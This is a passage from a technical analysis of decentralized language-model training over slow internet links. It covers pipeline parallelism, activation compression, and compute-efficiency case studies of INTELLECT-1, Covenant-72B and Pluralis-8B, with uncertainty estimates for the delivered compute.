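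Higher-quality training data can also increase the penalty. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that models trained on such data do best with fewer tokens per parameter. Better data lowers the loss of any model, but it also raises the optimal model size further above what a memory-limited network can train.

The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, because their memory use depends on total parameters but their compute depends on active ones. At 16 bytes each, DeepSeek v3's 671 billion parameters take 10.7 terabytes, the memory of 17 nodes with eight H100s each. A mixture-of-experts model small enough for a node that holds 35 billion parameters would have far fewer active ones. The node would therefore process text much faster and reach an extreme number of tokens per active parameter.

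The law describes dense models and has a single parameter count, P. For a mixture-of-experts model, using the active parameter count underestimates the model's quality, and using the total overestimates it. One can calculate both and treat the results as bounds, but χ may then exceed 1, because a mixture-of-experts model can reach a lower loss than a dense one for the same compute. A law fitted to similar models would be better. The memory problem is easier to solve, since different nodes can hold different experts. Epoch AI lists two projects that tried this, learning@home in 2020 and SPES in 2025.

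### Splitting a dense model across nodes

Several nodes can also share one replica of a dense model through pipeline parallelism, in which each node handles a group of layers called a stage. Activations pass forward from stage to stage, and gradients of the same size return in the backward pass. To keep all stages busy, the nodes split each batch into many small pieces, so that one stage can work on a new piece while the next stage processes the previous one.

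Unlike DiLoCo, this requires communication throughout the round. The traffic across each boundary between stages is

**bits per second, each way = width × bits per number × tokens per second**

where the width is the number of values that represent one token between layers.

Suppose the nodes of the running example form 50 pairs, and each pair trains a replica with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192. Each node still holds 35 billion parameters, so at 40% MFU it processes about 15,100 tokens per second, as before. At 16 bits per number, a token's activations take 131,000 bits. The pair therefore needs

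8,192 × 16 × 15,100 ≈ **2.0 Gbit/s**

in each direction. On links of 1 Gbit/s, the nodes would compute at most half the time. In a longer pipeline the middle nodes would need twice the bandwidth, because they exchange data with a neighbour on both sides.

Up to a point, larger models need less bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic, because of what Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) call the square-cube law in *SWARM Parallelism*. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes time proportional to n³, but sending the result takes time proportional to n². Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic per token but quadruples the arithmetic, so a node computing at the same speed needs half the bandwidth.

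In their tests, each stage ran on one V100, an older NVIDIA chip, with links of 500 megabits per second. The chips were busy 18% of the time with the narrow layers of BERT-base, a small language model from 2018. This rose to 32% with layers 4,096 wide and to 82% with layers 12,288 wide, the width of GPT-3. A round-trip delay of 100 milliseconds, similar to that between continents, reduced the 82% to 60%.

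The law assumes that a node keeps the same number of layers as the layers get wider, which takes more memory. Once the memory is full, wider layers mean fewer layers per node. Each node's arithmetic per token then stays constant while its traffic grows, so widening the model makes the bandwidth problem worse. Faster chips also need more bandwidth, and a node of eight H100s is far faster than a single V100.

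A pipeline needs a working node at every stage, so one departure can stop the whole group. SWARM assigns several nodes to each stage instead of using fixed groups, and sends each piece of text to a node that is free, giving faster nodes more work. Every few minutes, nodes can move from an overstaffed stage to an understaffed one. Ryabinin and colleagues simulated this rebalancing with 32 hours of data on nodes joining and leaving a real run. In the last hour, the network reached 89% of the best possible speed with rebalancing and 45% without it.

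Offloading lets one node fit a larger model by moving data such as the master weights and running averages to ordinary memory. This can reduce the memory needed on the chips from 16 bytes per parameter to 4, but copying data back and forth takes time. For layers of GPT-3's width, Ryabinin and colleagues measured 273 minutes per batch with ZeRO-Offload and 168 with SWARM. For layers 4,096 wide, offloading was faster, at 34 minutes against SWARM's 44. Offloading is therefore worth testing on nodes with plenty of ordinary memory and slow links.

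Consumer hardware depends on these methods more than servers do. Long (2024) points out in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an early argument for pipelines of small devices, that one layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes only about 2 GB at 16 bits. This figure covers only the weights. At 16 bytes per parameter, training the layer takes around 14 GB, which still fits on a 24 GB gaming card.

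### Compressing the activations

Compression errors partly cancel when replicas average their pseudo-gradients, but in a pipeline they build up from stage to stage. Pluralis Research tries to avoid these errors in *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) by restricting certain weight matrices so that the activations can vary in only a few directions. In the main tests, the software first subtracts the part of each 4,096-number vector that the next node can look up from the token. The remainder varies in only 40 directions, so the sender transmits 40 coordinates and the receiver rebuilds the full vector exactly. This cuts traffic by a factor of about 100, but the restricted model may learn less than an ordinary one.

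Ramasinghe and colleagues report no such loss of quality. A restricted model with 640 million parameters predicted text slightly better than an unrestricted one after the same number of training steps. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 chips in four regions of the world, with links as slow as 60 megabits per second, as fast as a set-up in one region. Without compression, training was 13 times slower.

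Snewin calculates the transfer time for one sequence of about 4,000 tokens in Node-0, Pluralis's volunteer training run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model. The sequence's activations take up 67 MB at 32 bits per number, so sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second link takes a little over five seconds. Compression reduces this to about 0.05 seconds.

An independent test was much less favourable to Subspace Networks. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky, 2026) compared them with its own method, MAPL, in which each boundary learns its own set of directions during training. All models of a given size trained on the same number of tokens. The table shows how much compression raised the loss at 1 billion parameters.

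| Method | Compression | Four stages | Eight stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace Networks | 8× | 13.9% | 15.1% |
| MAPL | 8× | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| MAPL with additional rounding | 16× | 3.0% | 2.3% |

A 14% higher loss would cancel more than 90% of the compute, which is hard to reconcile with Pluralis's results at 100× compression. Each team tested its own method against alternatives, and the two used different data and optimizers. Snewin also says that others have replicated Subspace Networks at 1 billion parameters. Until someone runs both methods under the same conditions at a larger scale, it is risky to assume that 100× compression does not raise the loss.

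The MAPL results are more useful for a cautious estimate. With eight stages, the compressed model's loss was 2.0% higher than the uncompressed model's. Under the 21st-power conversion from loss to compute, that gives an η_act of about 0.66, somewhat better than Rahman's conservative 0.56. The measurements are noisy, though. At 500 million parameters and four stages, the compressed model's loss was 1.9% *lower*.

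Loss may also understate the damage. With additional rounding, the 1-billion-parameter models had losses only 2% to 3% above the uncompressed model, but their average score on four benchmarks fell from 44% to about 32.5%, and they did little better than random guessing on each one. Builders should test a compressed pipeline on real tasks before relying on its loss.

### The running example in pairs

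With 8× compression, each pair of nodes needs 0.25 Gbit/s for activations, which a 1 Gbit/s link can carry. The larger replicas bring the model closer to its best size, and there are fewer of them to average. The next table uses the joint law for the replica penalty and deducts 8% for each boundary, as Rahman's conservative value implies. It discounts tokens before calculating χ. Every row has the same nominal compute.

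| Nodes per replica | Parameters | Replicas | Local-equivalent compute | χ | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 billion | 100 | 6.4 × 10²³ | 0.81 | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 70 billion | 50 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 0.99 | 6.9 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 140 billion | 25 | 6.9 × 10²³ | 0.89 | 6.1 × 10²³ |

Pairs deliver about a third more than single nodes. In groups of four, the model is too large for the number of tokens that remain after the discount, so χ falls again. Each node in a pair also downloads fewer updates, because it exchanges its half of the model with only 49 others. But if one node in a fixed pair fails, both stop, and nobody has tested MAPL above 1 billion parameters. The main estimate therefore assumes one replica per node, which gives 5.2 to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 8% of the network's rated compute.

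## Checking the method against completed runs

In the running example, 31% of the rated compute goes into training, and 8% remains after the deductions for slow links and model size. We can check the 31% against completed runs, because their developers publish token counts, which let us calculate the training compute as 6PD, and usually some details of their hardware. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are the two large runs with enough detail to estimate both training compute and rated compute. The 8% also depends on η, which is much harder to infer from a finished model.

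### INTELLECT-1

Jaghouar and colleagues trained INTELLECT-1 from 10 October to 22 November 2024, which they count as 42 days. The network grew from four nodes of eight H100s to 14 nodes, with a reported MFU between 36% and 41%. Running 14 nodes for all 42 days at this MFU would deliver 1.4 to 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, but training the model took only 6 × 10²² FLOP.

The number of training steps explains the difference. The learning rate began its final decline at step 74,700, about 80% of the way through, so the whole run had about 93,400 steps, or 934 rounds of 100 steps. A trillion tokens over that many steps is 10.7 million tokens per step. One node at the reported speed processes about 1.3 million tokens per step, so on average about eight nodes took part.

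Each round also had 38 minutes of computing, which leaves much of the 42 days unused:

| Activity | Days |
|---|---|
| Computing | 24.6 |
| Exchanging results | 1.1 to 6.5, depending on where the nodes were |
| Everything else | 11 to 16 |

Known interruptions explain only part of the last row. The network stopped for 30 to 60 minutes whenever a new node downloaded the model, but nodes joined only every few days, so these stops probably took less than a day in total. When four of twelve nodes disappeared at once, the team went back to an earlier checkpoint and lost the work done since. Failed exchanges, outages or rounds longer than 38 minutes could explain the rest.

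The published compute utilization of 83% to 96% therefore covers only the time when rounds were running. Over the whole calendar window, the nodes computed for 59% of the time. The 83% figure is also slightly too high, because it uses the median length of a global exchange, 469 seconds. The total time lost depends on the mean, which a few very slow exchanges raised to about 10 minutes. Using the mean gives a utilization of 79%.

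INTELLECT-1's published MFU already includes the time nodes spend waiting during exchanges. Without any exchanges, the nodes reached an MFU of 43.3%. Multiplying this by the 95.7% compute utilization for nodes in the United States gives 41.4%, which is the MFU that Jaghouar and colleagues report for those nodes.

Eight nodes have a rated compute of 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP over 42 days, of which 25% went into training.

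### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its nominal training compute is 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Each participant, or peer, ran at least eight B200s and was expected to process 11.8 million tokens in a 20-minute round. Its MFU was therefore

6 × 72.7 × 10⁹ × 11.8 × 10⁶ ÷ (1,200 s × 8 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) ≈ **24%**

This is well below INTELLECT-1's 43%, even though Covenant-72B's compute utilization of 94.5% is about as good as INTELLECT-1's best. The peers seldom waited for the network, but their chips ran at a quarter of their rated speed. Memory is one likely reason, because training a model of this size takes about 1,160 of the node's 1,400 GB, which leaves little for large batches. Money may also have been a factor. Participants earned cryptocurrency for useful updates, and according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI’s TGIF Recap*, the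 cost of B200s left them little room to optimize.

Nor did every peer's work reach the model. A validator program measured how much an update lowered the loss on small batches of text. It penalized peers whose updates helped more on random text than on the text assigned to them, since this suggests that they had copied someone else's work. On average 24.4 peers were active in a round, but only 16.9 had their updates included. The cap of 20 explains more than half of the difference, and Lidin and colleagues kept spare peers deliberately so that they could replace dropouts quickly. The share of rated compute that reached the model was

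0.24 × 0.945 × 16.9 ÷ 24.4 ≈ **16%**

This percentage assumes that rounds ran without breaks between them and that every included peer processed its full share of text. At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds, or 81 days. But the last checkpoint is from round 6,190, which raises the total to 91 days and lowers the percentage to 14%.

The extra rounds probably reflect how the team estimated tokens. Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report on the run, explains that peers sent only their updates, so nobody could count the text they had processed. The team multiplied the number of peers by the expected batch size, number of steps and sequence length, then subtracted some for failed uploads. Before any subtraction, 6,190 rounds come to 1.23 trillion tokens, and subtracting 11% leaves 1.1 trillion. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B*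 gives 1.2 trillion.

The token count is therefore an estimate based on the number of peers, so it agrees with the hardware count partly by construction. A peer with faster software could have processed more text than the formula assumes, in which case both the MFU and the nominal compute would be higher.

Templar Research gives 12 September 2025 as the run's start date. Epoch AI described the run as under way on 29 December, and TAO Daily had reported its completion by 9 February 2026. Pretraining therefore took between 108 and 150 days, and the 91 days of rounds account for 61% to 84% of that time.

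Downtime explains part of the gap. The validator sometimes ran out of memory, and when it failed, peers could lose track of the current model. Early rounds may also have been longer, because the team shortened the computing time per round when peers became faster. Rounds averaging 25 to 35 minutes would account for the whole gap without any downtime.

Low participation also affected the training recipe. The learning rate was supposed to fall steadily until the run reached its token target, but with fewer peers than planned, it would have fallen too early, so the team held it constant for 13,500 steps, or almost a week of rounds. When the loss later stopped improving, the team reduced the outer step size from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

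At least 70 different peers contributed at some point, about three times the average number active, so counting every participant would have overestimated the compute here too.

### A reported speed 13 times too high

Epoch AI put the "effective throughput" of Templar, Covenant AI's network, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in December 2025. Dividing the run's total of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by 81 days gives only 6.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and using 91 days gives 6.1 × 10¹⁶. At Epoch AI's speed, the network would have finished training in about six days.

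The peak speed of the chips explains the difference almost exactly. A B200 is rated at 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on dense 8-bit matrices, so the average number of active peers had a combined peak of

24.4 × 8 × 4.5 × 10¹⁵ ≈ **8.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s**

Four separate corrections lead from this peak to the speed over 81 days:

| Correction | Divide by |
|---|---|
| Use the dense 16-bit peak | 2.0 |
| Allow for an MFU of 24% | 4.2 |
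| Allow for exchanges between peers | 1.06 |
| Count only the updates included in the model | 1.44 |
| All four together | 12.8 |

The B200's sparse 16-bit rating is also 4.5 × 10¹⁵, so the match doesn't show which rating was used. Epoch AI doesn't explain how it arrived at 9 × 10¹⁷, but it is more likely to have mislabelled a peak speed as effective throughput than to have applied the 30% utilization it assumed for a Microsoft data centre. At 30%, the network would have needed more than 80 peers at once.

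The correction changes two comparisons. Epoch AI put frontier data centres at about 300 times Templar's speed, but with the lower figure they are more than 4,000 times faster. The running example's network is also larger than Templar, not smaller. Its rated speed is 7.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, while Templar's active peers had 4.4 × 10¹⁷ in the same 16-bit format.

### Delivered and rated compute

Much less is public about the other large runs. Nous Research trained Consilience 40B on its Psyche network, using an optimizer that exchanges results at every step but compresses them heavily, as the company's *Democratizing AI* describes. Training on 1.2 trillion tokens took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Lidin and colleagues call the run ongoing, but the model-hosting site Hugging Face lists the checkpoint's last update as 14 August, apparently in 2025. Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that it was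 moving on to smaller experiments. The number of nodes is unknown, so we can't compare hardware counts.

For Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter model, Epoch AI gives only a range, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which also covers INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. Even the low end would require training on 1.25 trillion tokens. The high end is twice the 6PD estimate for Consilience, so the range is probably accurate only to an order of magnitude.

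| Run and period | Delivered compute (FLOP) | Rated compute (FLOP) | Delivered ÷ rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, while rounds were running | 6.0 × 10²² | 1.5–1.7 × 10²³ | 36–41% |
| INTELLECT-1, all 42 days | 6.0 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²³ | 25% |
| Covenant-72B, 91 days of rounds | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 14% |
| Covenant-72B, 108 to 150 days | 4.8 × 10²³ | 4.1–5.7 × 10²⁴ | 8–12% |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ | Unknown | – |
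| Pluralis 8B | About 6 × 10²² or more | Unknown | – |

The rated figures use dense 16-bit speeds and the average number of active nodes. The figure for Covenant-72B's longer window counts peers as connected during interruptions, which may overstate the rated compute. Some peers also had more than eight chips, which would understate it.

While its rounds were running, INTELLECT-1 used its chips about as efficiently as a large cluster does. Dong and colleagues give an MFU of 38% to 43% for Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. Most of the additional compute that INTELLECT-1 lost was on days when no rounds ran.

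The running example's 31% is higher than either run achieved over its full window. The nominal compute would be 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at INTELLECT-1's 25% and 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP at Covenant-72B's 14%, instead of 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. INTELLECT-1 is the better guide to MFU because it used the same chips as the example, while Covenant-72B better represents an open network that has to reject some of the work it receives.

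Larger runs may need a different calculation. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (April 2026) describes Covenant-72B as still the largest completed run and a trillion-parameter model as the network's next goal. At 16 bytes per parameter, training that model would take 16 terabytes of memory, more than the combined memory of eleven nodes with eight B200s each. Peers would have to split each replica among themselves, so Covenant-72B's ratio would be of little use in estimating such a run.

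### What benchmarks reveal about η

The method makes a testable prediction for Covenant-72B. With 17 replicas, the joint law gives a penalty of 1.95 and an η of 0.51. The penalty would be 1.2, and η 0.82, if the penalty measured for 16 replicas at 512 million parameters kept shrinking with model size at the rate seen in small models. These two values of η imply that a cluster would need between 560 and 900 billion tokens to train an equally good model of the same shape.

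Benchmark results look better than that. The table averages the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran on every model. Random guessing would score about 32.

| Model | Training | Nominal compute (FLOP) | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 61.3 |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 69.6 |
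| K2 | Cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 69.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B matches K2 with 12% less compute, which would suggest an η slightly above 1. By the same reasoning, Consilience would have an η below 0.3, since it used more than three times as much compute as LLaMA-2-7B and scores far lower. But Consilience's training text included source code and many languages, and these English-language tests mostly don't measure skill in either.

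Data can change the scores quickly. In its last 90 rounds, Covenant-72B trained on a mixture of instructions, synthetic web text, code, mathematics and ordinary web text. These rounds made up only 1.3% of its tokens but raised its MMLU score from 62.5% to 67.1%, moving it from behind both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B to ahead of both.

An earlier comparison holds the number of tokens constant. According to Hugging Face's *Covenant72B*, the model's page on the site, Covenant-72B and K2 had these scores after 420 billion tokens each:

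| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 53.8 | 45.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| PIQA | 80.6 | 80.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.6 | 43.2 |
| HellaSwag | 77.1 | 78.2 |
| WinoGrande | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| MMLU | 47.5 | 50.0 |

Covenant-72B leads by seven to eight points on the two ARC tests, which consist of school science questions, and the other results are close. Slow links are unlikely to make a model better at school science, so the lead more probably comes from the training text. The optimizer may also have helped, because Lidin and colleagues saw gains on ARC and MMLU when they compared it with AdamW on the same data in small experiments.

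Small differences can also come from the evaluation itself. The Hugging Face page gives K2's final MMLU score as 63.9%, while Lidin and colleagues report 65.5%. The other six scores are almost identical, so both evaluations probably tested the same checkpoint. This 1.6-point gap is as large as Covenant-72B's final lead over K2.

The age of the comparison model also matters. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark rates Covenant-72B as comparable to models from 2023 or 2024. Comparing it with LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model, gives an η of about 1.75 if training methods have not improved since then. If Covenant-72B had benefited from two years of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's rate of threefold per year, its η would be 0.19. It probably benefited from some of that progress, because it combines a fairly standard architecture with a newer dataset.

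INTELLECT-1 can be compared more cleanly, with LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, which Meta trained on the same number of tokens using 4.2 × 10²² and 7.8 × 10²² FLOP respectively. On each test, a line through the two LLaMA scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, shows how much compute a LLaMA model would need to match INTELLECT-1.

| Test | LLaMA-7B | INTELLECT-1 | LLaMA-13B | Apparent η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
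| MMLU | 35.1 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 0.79 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50.4 | 52.1 | 56.1 | 0.84 |
| HellaSwag | 78.2 | 72.3 | 81.1 | 0.19 |

A real property of the training method should not vary fourfold between tests. INTELLECT-1's training data is a better explanation. More than half of it, and 80% in the final phase, came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. Such pages should help more with MMLU's exam questions than with HellaSwag's everyday situations. Centrally trained models also differ in their relative scores on the two tests. Falcon-7B, which took about as much compute as INTELLECT-1, scored 26.2% on MMLU and 78.2% on HellaSwag.

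Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single test. INTELLECT-1 would score about 98, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time with similar training compute. INTELLECT-1 should have been clearly better, because Qwen's model is much smaller and therefore heavily overtrained. With equal compute, the Chinchilla law gives Qwen's model a χ of about 0.1, compared with 0.8 for INTELLECT-1. Slow links may have held INTELLECT-1 back, or Qwen's developers may have had much better data, or both.

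### An experiment that would measure η

The closest thing to a controlled comparison at a useful scale used a model that had already finished pretraining. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company post-trained the same model twice, once on a cluster and once on 24 Psyche nodes that together processed 144,000 tokens per second. The two versions used different optimizers, so a difference between them would not isolate the effect of the links. The model had also already learned most of what it knows, so post-training reveals little about losses during pretraining.

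For Covenant-72B, a clean measurement would change only the training method and go through four steps:

1. Train the model on one cluster with data parallelism, using a constant learning rate for most of the run.
2. Copy the model at several points and finish each copy with a short period of falling learning rate. With end points at 400, 600, 800 and 1,100 billion tokens, this gives a curve of loss against compute.
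3. Train the same model on 1,100 billion tokens with 17 replicas, using Covenant-72B's compression, 30 inner steps and the same pattern of falling learning rates.
4. Find the number of tokens at which the cluster reaches the replicas' loss, and divide it by 1,100 billion. The result is η.

The replicas could all run inside one data centre, because slow links lengthen a run but don't change its outcome if the replicas exchange the same updates at the same intervals. To include the effect of peers coming and going, the experimenters could leave out replicas according to Covenant-72B's participation record. An additional run with one replica would separate the effect of averaging from any benefit of the optimizer.

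The measurement has to be precise. According to the Chinchilla law, an η of 0.51 would raise the final loss by 0.023, and an η of 0.82 would raise it by 0.006. That difference of 0.017 is no larger than the one Charles and colleagues found between two ways of choosing DiLoCo's settings at 10 billion parameters. Experimenters would therefore need to tune both methods carefully and repeat some runs with different random starting points to measure the noise.

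The four steps take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP without tuning or repeats, more than twice Covenant-72B's training compute. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% MFU would need about 33 days to run them. A smaller version could train a 10-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²² FLOP per run. Ten such runs, with between one and 64 replicas, would use a quarter of Covenant-72B's compute and show whether the penalty for many replicas keeps shrinking as models grow.

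## From one example to large networks, with error bars

The table summarizes the running example of 100 nodes with eight H100s each. The last column shows what remains after each deduction, using the central values.

| Factor | Low | Central | High | FLOP remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated compute | – | – | – | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| MFU | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Compute utilization | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
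| Effective node-days | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Sync interval and compression | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Averaging 100 replicas | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 7.0 × 10²³ |
| Model size (χ) | – | 0.79 | – | 5.5 × 10²³ |

The central replica factor, 0.37, divides compute by 2.7, which is between the divisors from Epoch AI's rule (2.5) and the joint law (3.0). χ has no range of its own because it follows from the other factors. Calculating χ from all the tokens the network processed, as Rahman does, would give a final figure of 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

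The ranges are judgments based on completed runs and small experiments. Covenant-72B's chips reached an MFU of 24%, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a range of 17% to 55% for the runs in its database. Compute utilization would fall to 0.76 if the links averaged 300 megabits per second, as they did in INTELLECT-1's ring. Interruptions and rejected updates left Covenant-72B with 42% to 58% of its node-days. The low replica factor applies if the penalty stops shrinking once models reach 2.4 billion parameters, and the high one applies if training uses an optimizer such as SPlus.

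### Combining the ranges

Multiplying all the low values gives a local-equivalent compute of 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, and multiplying all the high values gives 2.1 × 10²⁴, 25 times as much. Both results are very unlikely, because each requires every factor to be at the same end of its range.

A better method uses logarithms, which turn the product of the factors into a sum. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms also add up. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the logarithm follows a bell curve. The middle 90% of a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so

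**σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29**

| Factor | σ | σ² | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU | 0.21 | 0.044 | 19% |
| Compute utilization | 0.08 | 0.006 | 3% |
| Effective node-days | 0.17 | 0.028 | 12% |
| Sync interval and compression | 0.16 | 0.024 | 10% |
| Averaging 100 replicas | 0.37 | 0.134 | 57% |
| All factors | 0.49 | 0.236 | |

In natural logarithms, the combined 90% range extends 1.645 × 0.49 = 0.80 on either side of the middle, a factor of 2.2 in each direction. The middle is the product of each factor's geometric mean, √(low × high), or 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP of local-equivalent compute. Applying χ to the middle and both ends gives a quality-adjusted estimate of **3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, with a 90% range of 1.9 to 6.8 × 10²³**.

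The central values gave 5.5 × 10²³, but under these assumptions the network has only about a one in six chance of reaching that figure, because most of the factors can fall much further below their central values than they can rise above them. The central values also describe a better-run network than INTELLECT-1 or Covenant-72B. Builders can use 5.5 × 10²³ as a target, but a forecast should be closer to 4 × 10²³.

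The replica penalty contributes more than half of the variance. If it were known exactly, the error factor would fall from 2.2 to 1.7, but measuring it takes a series of large training runs. Testing a node's MFU takes a few hours and would reduce the error factor only to 2.1.

### Factors that depend on each other

χ depends on everything above it in the table. A network that delivers less compute trains its model on fewer tokens, so it overtrains the model less and χ rises. In the example, a 10% loss of local-equivalent compute reduces the quality-adjusted figure by only about 7%. Giving χ its own independent range would therefore exaggerate the uncertainty.

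Raising MFU lowers compute utilization, because faster computing doesn't shorten the transfer. Going from 25% to 50% MFU lowers utilization from 94% to 89%, so the node completes 89% more work instead of 100% more. Adding inner steps to each round raises utilization, but it also raises the final loss and the amount of work lost when a node fails. An estimator should try different numbers of steps and recalculate all three rows of the table for each.

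If only 65 of the 100 nodes are available, nominal compute drops by 35%, but local-equivalent compute drops by only 29% because there are fewer replicas to average. If all 100 nodes are present but the whole network is down for a third of the time, local-equivalent compute drops by the same proportion as nominal compute.

Estimates of other factors may be wrong in the same direction. The evidence on compression, inner steps and replicas comes mostly from small models, so if large models tolerate one of these better than expected, they may well tolerate the others better too. Treating the errors in the two rows for these factors as perfectly correlated adds 2 × 0.16 × 0.37 to the variance and widens the final range to 1.6–7.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

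When many factors are correlated, a simulation is easier than adding correlation terms. A program draws random values for the basic inputs, such as link speed, node count and MFU, and calculates utilization, η and χ from them. It repeats this several thousand times, and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 90% range.

### What doubling each resource buys

The next table starts from the central values and shows how much each change multiplies the three kinds of compute.

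| Change | Nominal | Local-equivalent | Quality-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the days | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.57 |
| Twice the nodes | 1.84 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| Twice the memory per node, with a 70-billion-parameter model | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.26 |
| Twice the bandwidth | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Twice the days and twice the memory | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.33 |

Doubling the days and doubling the nodes both provide 20,000 node-days before losses, but the extra days improve the model more. They add rounds in sequence, so each new round starts from a model trained in all the earlier ones, and the network still averages 100 pseudo-gradients at a time. Extra nodes start each round from the same weights as the others, and their pseudo-gradients partly repeat or cancel one another, so the replica penalty grows by about 16%.

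With 200 nodes, each node also downloads twice as many updates, which lowers utilization from 91% to 84%. An 8-bit ring would avoid most of this loss, but not the replica penalty. The total batch would also double to 80 million tokens, and the table does not include any loss from that.

Longer runs also have drawbacks. A 200-day run needs about 20 trillion tokens of text and commits the builders to one training recipe for more than six months. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times account for about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. Under Epoch AI's limit of about nine months per run, builders could double the length of the running example once but not twice.

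More memory doesn't increase nominal compute, but it lets the same nodes train a better-sized model. It also makes extra training days more useful. Doubling both memory and days yields 2.33 times the quality-adjusted compute, more than the 1.98 times that the separate gains would suggest, because a 70-billion-parameter model can make better use of the additional text.

More bandwidth would hardly help here because the nodes already spend 91% of their time computing. Builders could instead use the faster links to halve the inner steps to 150, but that would raise η by only about 3%. On 100-megabit-per-second links, doubling the bandwidth would raise utilization from 51% to 68%, a gain of about a third.

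An unofficial online calculator, *(Streaming) DiLoCo Simulator*, lets you try such changes quickly. For a fixed number of tokens, the computing time it estimates is inversely proportional to the number of chips, while the time for each exchange between sites stays almost the same. It assumes an MFU of about 50% and leaves out failures and late arrivals, so its durations are best cases.

### A network of consumer cards in 2026

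The running example uses expensive servers, but *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on a network of mostly consumer cards. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. The software split the model into seven pipeline stages, so each card held only one stage.

In total, 330 outside nodes took part, but the network admitted only about 60 at a time. Pluralis supplied another 44 nodes after it opened the run to the public. The network of about 105 nodes processed roughly 170,000 tokens per second, or 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of pooled capacity. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rated speed of about 4.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, equivalent to 41 H100s. The running example has about the same number of nodes but 800 H100s, so node count alone is a poor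 guide to a network's compute.

Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP for the whole run, or 6.2 × 10¹⁰ per token. The cards processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations they could perform at rated speed, so they used about 26% of that speed. The team's baseline, a centralized H100 system, reached about 41%. Over the full 40 days, the run averaged 145,000 tokens per second, or about 22% of rated speed. That average is close to INTELLECT-1's 25%, even though Avraham and colleagues' network ran on consumer cards and had 669 arrivals and 607 departures.

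The comparison with the H100 baseline covers only speed, not how well the model learns. Avraham and colleagues report that the training loss stayed close to that of a centralized reference run. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, training got worse only when fewer than about 85% of the nodes took part in the averaging.

Volunteers were not scarce at this scale. Computers at 612 internet addresses tried to join, and the network admitted 208 of them at least once. Even if all 612 had taken part at once, the outside fleet would have been only ten times larger.

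### Folding@home's speed after the deductions

The Folding@home scenario that Epoch AI published in December 2025 comes to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 100 days, before any deduction. Suppose first that modern servers supply this rated compute. Only 307 nodes with eight H100s each would be enough. The running example's assumptions then lead to these totals:

| Amount | Assumptions | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Rated compute | 307 nodes for 100 days | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
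| Nominal training compute | MFU 0.40, utilization 0.77, node-days 0.85 | 5.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Local-equivalent compute | Sync interval and compression 0.89, replica penalty 3.4 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
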